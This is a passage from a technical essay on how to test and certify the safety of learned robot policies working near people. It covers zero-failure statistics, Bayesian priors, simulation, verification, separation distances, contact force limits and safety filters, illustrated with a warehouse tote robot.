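The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for n above 30. The paper was written for surgeons, who may call an operation safe because none of their patients has had a complication yet.

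Fifty clean trials therefore allow a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and a thousand allow 0.3%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the robot's failure rate is below the bound, but that chance also depends on how likely a low failure rate was before any testing.

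Adding the bounds for separate components makes the combined bound too pessimistic. If the scanner passes 1,000 detection tests and the brakes pass 1,000 stopping tests, the 95% upper bound on each failure probability is 0.3%, and adding them gives 0.6% for the chance that either fails. But if the two failure probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the probability that both sets of tests come out clean is about e^(−1000(p₁+p₂)), so the 95% bound on the sum is still 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this accumulated pessimism as a shortcoming of the rule.

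For a robot in continuous use, hours are a more natural unit than trials. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The example fleet runs 500,000 hours a year, so it would need six years to show this and sixty to show a rate below 10⁻⁷, the lower limit.

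Even a robot that meets the requirement will often fail at least once during such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. After one failure, the fleet needs 4.7 million hours in total, or nine and a half years, to support the same claim. After two, it needs 6.3 million hours.

### The classic results

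In 1993 two papers made this argument about critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight controls. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate. PL d is at the demanding end of the moderate range, which is why the tote fleet needs decades at most.

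Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If every rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after the clean hours the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

$$R(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

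If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a clean first year, such an observer should give the tote fleet a 1 in 2 chance of one more clean year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

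Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure after the 40th failure was 289 units of running time. Testing had by then taken 22 times that long. By the 130th failure the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. The common faults turn up early, so later testing finds rarer ones, and removing each of these improves the software less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and fixing a neural network usually means retraining it, which changes the whole network.

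*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly for SIL 4, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Large fleets would collect hours much faster. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship around 82,000 humanoids this year. If all of them ran for 5,000 hours a year, they would log 3 million hours in less than three days. But nobody can pool those hours into one claim, because the machines, their software and the places they work differ. The people working beside them would also be part of the test.

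### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a device before testing it. The maker of a safety scanner may have decades of records on similar devices, and reviewers may have checked its small program line by line. The assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine such evidence with test results, but must first specify a complete probability distribution (a "prior") over all possible failure rates. When the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. An assessor who chooses a prior for convenience therefore adds assumptions that nobody can defend.

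Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷". CBI then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao and colleagues proved what that worst prior looks like. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the product meets it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After a clean record, the worst prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. This makes the good products as poor as the statement allows, and makes the bad ones as hard as possible to detect by testing. For rates per hour, the confidence that the rate is below p after T clean hours is then at least

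$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-pT}}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
T=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\theta}$$

The table applies this to the protective stop, with p at 10⁻⁶, ε at 10⁻⁷ and C at 95%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ | Clean hours needed | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 6.5 |
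| 10% | 5.7 million | 11.4 |
| Rule of three, for comparison | 3.0 million | 6.0 |

Strong prior evidence shortens testing by more than four years, but weak prior evidence makes the test longer than the classical one. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10% confidence.

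No amount of testing supports a claim below ε, because the assessor's statement gives no reason to believe in anything better. Failures can make CBI require more testing than the classical method. When Zhao and colleagues assumed 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers, CBI with 90% prior confidence required 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

The result therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products, all similar to the new one and all shown to have met the target. A scanner manufacturer might be able to produce such a record. The builder of a learned policy would struggle to name one similar policy that has been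 shown to injure people less than once in 10 million hours, since showing it would take 30 million hours. For the tote robot, CBI strengthens the case for the scanner but adds very little to the case for the policy.

The method can also apply evidence from one site to another. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and asked how many more it must drive in a second city. It needs no more if the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million, more than the first city required, if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is high partly because the strong prior belief concerned only the first city. A warehouse company that plans to reuse its results at a second site should therefore gather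 evidence about how the sites compare, such as the width of the aisles and how often people enter them.

Some statisticians reject deliberate pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", using all the available information and reporting the full uncertainty. A cautious upper bound can mislead later decisions. For example, a company choosing between two scanners might reject the better one just because it has had fewer tests. Zhao and colleagues agree that careless conservatism is dangerous. They show that the worst-case prior for one question can give an optimistic answer to another, so each question needs its own calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025) did this for the probability that software will run without failure, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference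 Problems*.

A candid estimate seems better for an engineer comparing designs, but a pessimistic one is easier to defend when a certifier is accepting a risk on behalf of pickers who had no say in it.

### Tests have to resemble use

All these calculations assume, as Littlewood and Strigini require, that test cases are statistically representative of what the system will meet in operation. A product's reliability depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from measurements in another.

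Speeding up the tests can make the entries less like those that happen in real use. PL d allows the stop to miss at most one entry in 4 million, and showing that takes 12 million entries without a miss. The fleet would need six years to collect them. A test rig that pushes a dummy into the zone every 10 seconds makes 360 entries an hour, so ten rigs running day and night would finish in less than five months. Their results would be excellent evidence about worn relays and brakes. But if the dummy always enters upright, from the left and at the same speed, they would provide almost no evidence about whether the stop works when a picker crawls in after a dropped label.

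The extreme case is a test with no people in it. Let r be the number of entries an hour and q the probability that the robot injures someone during an entry, so the injury rate is λ = rq per hour. If nobody enters during the test, r is zero, and the probability of a million hours without an injury is e⁰ = 1, whatever the value of q. Because the result is equally likely for every q, Bayes' theorem leaves the assessor's beliefs about q unchanged. A robot that never touches anyone and a robot that strikes everyone within reach would both complete the test without an injury. The rule of three would still give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, but that bound would be valid only for empty aisles.

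The bound on q depends on the number of encounters. If the trial had included people and logged 10,000 entries without an injury, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. At 2 million entries a year, that still allows up to 600 injuries a year.

The mix of encounters matters as well. If one entry in 1,000 involves someone crouching, the log contains about 10 of them, and 10 clean trials allow a failure rate of 26%. The overall bound remains valid while crouching stays rare. During a stocktake, when perhaps one entry in ten involves crouching, the true injury rate could be as high as 2.6% per entry, almost 90 times the bound. (The Good–Turing estimate is useful here for judging how many kinds of encounter the log has missed.)

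Trials can also be less independent than they look. If the same five colleagues each walk past the robot 2,000 times, the log has 10,000 entries but mostly records how the robot behaves around those five people. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that conservative methods can avoid assuming independence. An assessor can use such methods to check how much a claim depends on that assumption.

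The log also needs to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, and some logs record both simply as failures. They found that data from such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

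Sorting the failures takes work because, when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, an analyst has to rely on a model to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Likewise, after each protective stop by the tote robot, someone has to judge from the recordings whether the arms would have reached the person.

### How developers test learned policies

Robotics research involves far less testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers can typically run only 10 to 60 real trials in each setting, because people have to reset the scene every time and large policies run slowly. Even if a policy succeeded in all of 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be 5.8%.

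Most of these trials compare two policies. In an ordinary test, the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and analyses the results once. If the result is unclear, running ten more trials and testing again is a form of p-hacking, because each extra analysis is another opportunity for one policy to look better by chance. With five evenly spaced analyses, a nominal 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist grows to about 14%.

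Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, called STEP, that lets an evaluator check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. The evaluator first chooses the acceptable risk of a false result and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the number of successes for each policy and the number of trials so far determine whether the evaluator declares the new policy better, declares it no better, or continues. Snyder and colleagues calculated the boundaries between these decisions in advance so that the total risk over all the checks stays within the chosen limit, even for the pair of policies that is hardest to tell apart. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the policies are too closely matched, the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision.

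For the tote robot, STEP would be a good way to find out whether a new policy triggers fewer protective stops, since stops are frequent. It would help little with injuries. If one policy strikes someone in 1 of 1,000 entries and another in 1 of 10,000, then 50 trials of each will most likely produce no strikes, and STEP will have nothing to compare.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends policy comparison beyond success-or-failure scores. This could be useful in safety tests, because an engineer who records the smallest distance between the arm and the dummy learns something from every trial, including those without contact. But to estimate the probability of contact from measured distances of 20 or 30 cm, the engineer has to assume how the rarest distances are distributed, because the trials did not show this.

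The Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes what a policy has been shown to do from how reliably it works in use, where conditions vary without limit and errors compound. Agia's remedies, which include monitors that detect a coming failure, operate around the policy and do not require proving it reliable first.

### Simulators and learned world models

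In principle, simulation allows as many trials as the budget covers. By 2020, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Programmers build the scene in a physics simulator, and the software calculates forces and camera images. A learned world model is instead a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. To test a policy in one, the evaluator gives the policy a real image, passes the movement it chooses to the world model, returns the predicted image to the policy, and repeats until the task ends. A person or another model judges the result. *Beyond Binary Success* cites several recent papers on this approach, including one that evaluates Google's Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on Veo, Google's video model.

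Developers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing success rates. Suppose five policies succeed in 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of real trials, and in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but every estimate is 10 points too low. A developer can still use it to choose between policies, but a safety case needs the absolute rate of a rare event, so a high correlation between success rates is weak support.

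A short calculation shows how far agreement can take a safety claim. A policy can fail in reality only if it also fails in simulation or if the two disagree, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{disagreement})$$

Suppose an engineer reproduces 1,000 real encounters in simulation and the outcomes match every time. By the rule of three, simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 0.3% of encounters. If the policy completes a million simulated encounters without a failure, its failure rate in simulation is at most 0.0003%, but the upper bound on its real failure rate is the sum of the two, still about 0.3%. Without some other reason to trust the simulator, the million simulated runs add almost no evidence to the 1,000 real ones. Snyder and colleagues likewise value simulators for saving effort but call real-world evaluation indispensable.

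Learned world models may also lack data on collisions between robots and people. The tote robot's demonstrations give a world model no more exposure to people than they gave the policy. General video includes people, but probably very few being struck by a robot arm. A model trained on it may therefore show a simulated picker drifting aside when the simulated arm reaches them.

### Stress testing and importance sampling

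Engineers can also look for failures deliberately. For mechanical parts, stress testing supports a strong argument. If the arms stop in time with a tote 20% heavier than any in the warehouse, they will stop in time with the lighter ones, because stopping distance grows smoothly with load.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that software can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one, because its failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some measurable stress. They regard stress testing as a way to debug software, not to measure its reliability. A learned policy could stop for a dummy 30 cm away in dim light but carry on towards one 50 cm away in full light, because the second image happens to resemble a stack of totes. Each failure that a stress test finds is valuable because it becomes a defeater that somebody has to answer. If a test finds no failures,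 its value depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

Importance sampling turns a deliberately difficult test into an estimate of real risk. The tester draws situations x from a distribution g that contains many dangerous ones, then weights each failure by how common its situation is in reality, f(x), relative to the test:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{trial } i \text{ fails}]$$

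Suppose one entry in 1,000 involves crouching, but the tester includes crouching in half of 2,000 trials. The robot fails in 20 of these and in none of the upright trials. Each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.002/2,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would take about a million entries to produce 20 such failures.

The tester has to know beforehand how common each situation is. If crouching is ten times as common as assumed, the real risk is ten times the estimate. The test distribution must also include every situation in which the robot can fail. Nobody in these trials pressed reset while someone was crouching, so the estimate leaves out failures of that kind, and the results don't reveal the omission. Even the 1,000 upright trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which is 150 times the estimate. The method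 is therefore a very efficient way to measure the failures the tester expected, but it doesn't rule out others.

The cross-entropy method can search for failures when the tester does not know which conditions cause them. It samples widely at first, keeps the runs that came closest to harm, shifts the sampling towards their conditions, and repeats. The search needs thousands of runs, so in practice it needs a simulator. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that accelerated and scenario-based methods typically assume the tester has validated simulation models, detailed failure data or a complete prior. All three are hard to obtain for a robot that has never worked near people.

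### Formal verification of neural networks

Testing checks a sample of a network's possible inputs, whereas a formal verification tool tries to prove that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a defined set. If it cannot, it may produce a counterexample or run out of time.

One basic technique is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and outputs zero if the result is negative (a "ReLU" neuron). If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives guaranteed limits on the final output, but they are often too wide. For example, if two neurons both carry the same value x, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. A verification tool can tighten the limits by splitting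 each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two cases, one where it is active and one where it outputs zero, but in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every neuron.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each of its networks has 300 ReLU neurons and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

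Verification tools have since improved greatly. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but they covered only small changes to particular images. A VLA typically has billions of parameters, and its policy has to run repeatedly while the scene changes in response to its actions.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to define what to prove. The condition for ACAS Xu is easy to write because distance and angle are inputs to the network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and none of them is the distance to a person. Proving that a robot will not strike a person would therefore require a mathematical definition of which images contain a person, and where, and no such definition exists. The proof would also need a model of how the arm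 and the person move after each command, because a strike depends on the arm's path over time.

Engineers can work around the missing definition of a person, but each method proves something narrower. They can prove that the policy's movement stays nearly the same when every pixel in one photograph of a picker changes slightly. If the picker takes half a step, thousands of pixels change a great deal, and the proof no longer applies. Engineers can also use a renderer that draws people from a few parameters, such as position and posture, and try to prove the condition for all parameter values, but the result would cover only the people the renderer can draw. They could also use a learned person detector as the definition, but the proof would then depend on the detector being right.

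Proofs are more practical for the tote robot's safety controller. Its inputs are a few signals, so an engineer can directly write the condition that the controller must remove power from the arms within a stated time whenever the scanner reports someone in the protective zone. Littlewood and Strigini caution that any proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not the product itself. For example, the controller's logic could be provably correct even if someone had mounted the robot's scanner 10 cm too high.

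## Protecting people without relying on the policy

A safety laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam across a flat plane and times the reflections to measure distances. It signals a stop if anything above a minimum size stays inside a programmed boundary for a few sweeps. The scanner cannot distinguish people from objects, so a shin and a fallen tote trigger the same stop, whether or not the policy can recognise a person.

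Shelves also trigger the stop, but the robot has to reach right up to them, so the integrator ends the protective zone at the front edge of the shelf. If the racking is open at the back, someone in the next aisle can reach through it towards the arms without entering the zone. A solid back panel is probably the cheapest way to prevent this.

### The separation distance

The protective zone must be large enough that the arms come to rest before an approaching person reaches them. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose rules ISO has since moved into ISO 10218-2, gives the minimum distance between a person and the nearest moving part of the robot. If both move at constant speed until the brakes act, the formula is

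$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term is the distance the person covers. Engineers normally use a walking speed v_h of 1.6 m/s and assume the person keeps walking during both the reaction time T_r, which ends when braking starts, and the stopping time T_s. The second term is how far the robot travels at speed v_r before the brakes act, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance part of a body can get past the boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

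The tote robot reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, covering 0.15 m as it brakes from 1.0 m/s. Its three allowances total 0.3 m. The table compares this case with one where the sensor is slower and one where the arm is slower, assuming the arm always brakes at the same rate.

| Distance in cm | Scanner, arm at 1.0 m/s | Camera pipeline with 0.5 s reaction, arm at 1.0 m/s | Scanner, arm at 0.25 m/s |
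|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 64 | 128 | 28 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 10 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Stopping distance | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Allowances | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 119 | 223 | 61 |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required separation, because the person covers 16 cm in that time and the arm covers 10 cm. The camera pipeline's extra 0.4 s therefore adds more than a metre. In an aisle 3 m wide, this could be enough to make the robot stop whenever someone walks past.

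Slowing the arm has the opposite effect, so integrators often use two boundaries. For the tote robot, an outer boundary at about 1.4 m would slow the arms to 0.25 m/s before a walking person reached the inner boundary at 61 cm, where the arms would stop. A picker could then work a metre away while the robot continued slowly.

The robot's speed in the formula has to be a limit that a safety function enforces. The formula can't use the policy's usual tool speed of 0.6 m/s if nothing prevents the policy from commanding 1.5 m/s. The limit also has to apply to the tool's speed relative to the floor, because the base may be driving while an arm extends. The formula also assumes that people walk, so someone running at 3 m/s needs another 56 cm of separation.

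The intrusion allowance, C, is the easiest term to get wrong. Suppose it makes up 20 of the 30 cm of allowances. A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects an ankle, but a picker bending forward may have a hand a metre ahead of that ankle. To allow for this reach, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning protective sensors, sets C for a horizontal field at height H to 1.2 m − 0.4H, with a minimum of 0.85 m. At a height of 20 cm, C is 1.12 m, which raises the total from 1.19 m to 2.11 m. To use 1.19 m, the tote robot needs sensors that would detect the hand itself, which requires coverage at arm height as well as near the floor.

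### Limits on permitted contact

Separation monitoring prevents contact. ISO/TS 15066 also describes power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. This protects people even if no sensor has detected them.

The force limits depend on whether the body part can move away. If the robot clamps a hand or a chest against something solid, the limit is 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg. If the body can recoil, the limit for a brief impact is twice as high. The face has a limit of only 65 N, and the doubling does not apply to any part of the head.

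The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would have felt some pain at that pressure. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave some margin. But the study included no children or frail people, and the builder of a home robot can't assume the same margin protects them. The force limits come mainly from an earlier review of published injury research.

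An engineer can estimate the peak force of an impact by treating the body part as a mass on a spring. If the arm's energy all goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}$$

Here v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. It defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of the load. If the tote robot's moving parts weigh 20 kg and the load weighs 5 kg, m_R is 15 kg and μ is 10.9 kg. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s would then hit a chest with about 520 N, nearly twice the 280 N limit for a brief impact. To stay within the limit, the arm could move at no more than 0.54 m/s.

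Even a low force may produce too much pressure for contact to be allowed. A push of 100 N through the corner of a tote, with a contact area of 0.25 cm², produces 400 N/cm², while the limit for sustained contact at the breastbone is 120 N/cm². The engineer therefore has to assess the load and the gripper as well as the arm, and then measure real impacts with a force gauge and pressure-sensitive film.

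For the tote robot, contact limits would be most useful inside the shelf, where the scanner has poor coverage. The safety controller could cap the arms at 0.5 m/s whenever they extend past the shelf's front edge and leave them at 1.0 m/s elsewhere. This would add about a second to each placement. The lower speed would reduce the harm from hitting someone who reaches through from the other side, but a hand could still be caught between the tote and an upright.

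### Filters that correct the policy's commands

A protective stop interrupts the task. A safety filter is meant to avoid the need for one by replacing an unsafe command with a similar safe one before it reaches the motors. Most such filters use a condition called a control barrier function.

The engineer first writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

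$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In other words, the robot may use up its remaining margin only at a rate proportional to that margin. If it always uses the maximum permitted rate, h shrinks as e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it.

Suppose one of the tote robot's arms moves in a straight line towards a pillar at distance d and must stay 0.3 m away. Then h = d − 0.3. If the arm approaches at speed u, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes

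$$u \le \alpha(d-0.3)$$

With α at 2 per second, an arm 1.0 m away may approach at up to 1.4 m/s, so the filter leaves a command of 1.0 m/s unchanged. At 0.5 m the limit is 0.4 m/s, and at 0.3 m it is zero. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it to the limit. With several joints and obstacles, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the policy's.

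The brakes restrict how large α can be. An arm that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at αu, which is at most 2 m/s² here. The tote robot's arms can do this because they stop from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s, a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². If the engineer chose an α of 5 to let the arms work faster near obstacles, the arms would need to decelerate at 5 m/s² and would overrun the boundary.

A moving person is much harder for the filter than a pillar. If someone walks towards the arm at speed w, the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.3) − w. With w at 1.6 m/s and d at 1.0 m, the arm has to retreat at 0.2 m/s. At 0.6 m it has to retreat at its full speed of 1.0 m/s. Any closer, the arm cannot retreat fast enough to satisfy the condition, so the guarantee fails. The retreating arm may also move towards somebody else. An engineer can start the retreat earlier by allowing for the person's possible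 speed in the margin, but the margin then becomes something like the separation distance.

The filter also needs a value for d. If its estimate of the pillar's position is off by 10 cm, the arm may stop 20 cm from the pillar. If the filter has no data about an obstacle, it passes the policy's command through unchanged.

*VLSA* describes a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, that attaches to an existing VLA. A vision-language model identifies objects in the scene that could obstruct the robot, and the barrier condition keeps the robot clear of them. The paper reports a 59.16% improvement in obstacle avoidance, which is a valuable gain. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only obstacles that the vision-language model has identified and located correctly, so there is no barrier around a picker's forearm if the model overlooks it.

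### The ATACOM safety layer

ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), the filter that Tölle and colleagues placed behind π0 and Octo, uses different mathematics. The engineer writes each safety condition as a smooth function g that must stay at or below zero. For a table, g could be the height of the tabletop minus the height of the tool. Together the conditions define a surface, the manifold, in a space that represents both the robot's state and its remaining margins. At each moment, ATACOM computes the directions that stay on this surface and converts the policy's command into a movement along them. Near the table, for example, it reduces the tool's downward motion and leaves the sideways motion largely unchanged.

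The command that reaches the motors has three parts:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

The first part compensates for changes in the constraints that would happen whatever the policy commanded, such as those caused by the robot's existing motion. The second brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit, and is otherwise zero. The matrix B reshapes the policy's own command. All three depend on the robot's current state s, and a computer can update them faster than a large policy can produce new commands. Tölle and colleagues give the example of a policy running at 15 commands a second and a safety layer running at 60.

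To apply the layer to obstacles, imaginary spheres covered critical parts of the robot and a box enclosed each object. A segmentation network called SAM2 outlined the objects in images from several cameras, and depth measurements turned the outlines into three-dimensional boxes. The layer then kept every sphere from touching any box.

In the pick-and-place experiments, every movement made with the layer met the written constraints. The average success rate stayed about the same. It rose on the easiest task, because the arm no longer hit the table and could line up its grasp better, but fell slightly on the two tasks with obstacles. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average, compared with 23 without the layer. The largest increase was on the middle task, from 23 to 30 seconds.

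*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising result from air hockey on a real robot. Without the ATACOM layer, Octo's violations grew as training went on and reduced its success rate, even though its demonstrations came from an expert that played safely. With the layer, Octo stayed within the limits at every stage of training and scored more often. The expert had not used ATACOM, so Octo needed no special demonstrations to work with the layer.

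These results support using such a layer for tables, joint limits and a robot's own body, but they provide much less support for using it to protect people. ATACOM requires both written constraints and a model of how the robot responds to commands, and Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that formulating all the constraints for a particular scene can be demanding. Vision-language models might eventually write some of these constraints, but according to the paper, researchers had so far used such models only to add rules like "keep the cup upright" to an existing set.

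For the tote robot, a filter would be a sensible addition above the protective stop. An engineer can measure the floor, the shelves and the robot's own arms once and write them as constraints. The filter would prevent many collisions with shelves and the spills that follow. The safety case for people would still rely on the scanner and the stop, because neither depends on a list of known obstacles. The filter therefore does not need a performance level, provided that the stopping tests include the worst commands it could send.

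### Learned person detection as a safety function

A network that distinguishes people from pallets would spare the robot many unnecessary stops. But its output always describes an image captured earlier, so the separation distance has to allow for everything that could have happened since.

For the tote robot, if τ is the time from the moment the camera captured the image to the start of braking, the separation distance in metres is

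$$S(\tau)=0.93+2.6\,\tau$$

which gives 1.19 m at 0.1 s and 2.23 m at 0.5 s. Suppose the cameras show that nobody is within 3 m. By this formula, that information is good for about 0.8 s. If no newer image has produced an answer in time for braking to begin by then, the robot has to slow down or stop. A slow or crashed network then interrupts the work but does not leave the robot moving on old information.

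Labels age as well. If the network decides that a shape in the aisle is a pallet, a small margin seems reasonable, but a person could step out from behind the pallet before the next answer arrives. A robot that always assumes a person would never get past the pallet. If the robot trusts the latest label completely, it may drive its arm close to the pallet just as a hand appears. A margin that widens as the label ages is a compromise between the two. Let p be the robot's working probability that the shape is a person. After each answer, p starts at a value p₁ that reflects the answer, then drifts back towards a cautious value p₀:

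$$p(\tau)=p_0+(p_1-p_0)\,e^{-\tau/T}$$

Suppose a pallet needs a margin of 0.30 m, a person needs 1.19 m, and the margin rises linearly with p between those values. If p₁ is 0.1 after the answer "pallet", p₀ is 0.9 and T is 0.5 s, the margin starts at 0.39 m and grows to 0.84 m after half a second and 1.00 m after one second. Another answer of "pallet" would shrink it again, so the robot would pass the pallet only while the evidence was recent.

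The clock has to start when the camera captures the image, because starting it when the answer arrives leaves out the processing time, which may be the largest delay. If the tracking software loses the pallet and then picks up a different shape nearby, the old label must not carry over to the new shape. An unreadable answer should count as a person. After the answer "person", the margin should stay at its maximum, even though the formula alone would let it shrink slightly towards the cautious value.

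The wider margin still protects only against outdated labels. If the network labels a crouching picker as a pallet, the margin is 0.39 m from the start, and the network may repeat the mistake with each new image.

NVIDIA's forklift design handles stale information more simply, using software that discards events whose timestamps show they arrived too late. The software also combines events from several cameras and forwards only those that meet a high confidence threshold. An assessor should ask which events this threshold applies to, because a high threshold makes sense for "the area is clear" but would cause the system to miss more people if applied to "a person has entered".

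### Digit 5 and the evidence for it

The most prominent attempt to use learned detection to let a humanoid work near people is Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argued that nobody can fill a warehouse with 150 robots that each need plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 feet.

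Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, published before the launch, describes the company's goal as "cooperative safety", meaning that a robot shares a space with people without barriers but at a safe distance. This still protects people by keeping them apart from the robot, so it does not cover a robot that hands things to people or works right beside them. The onboard human detection runs on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer.

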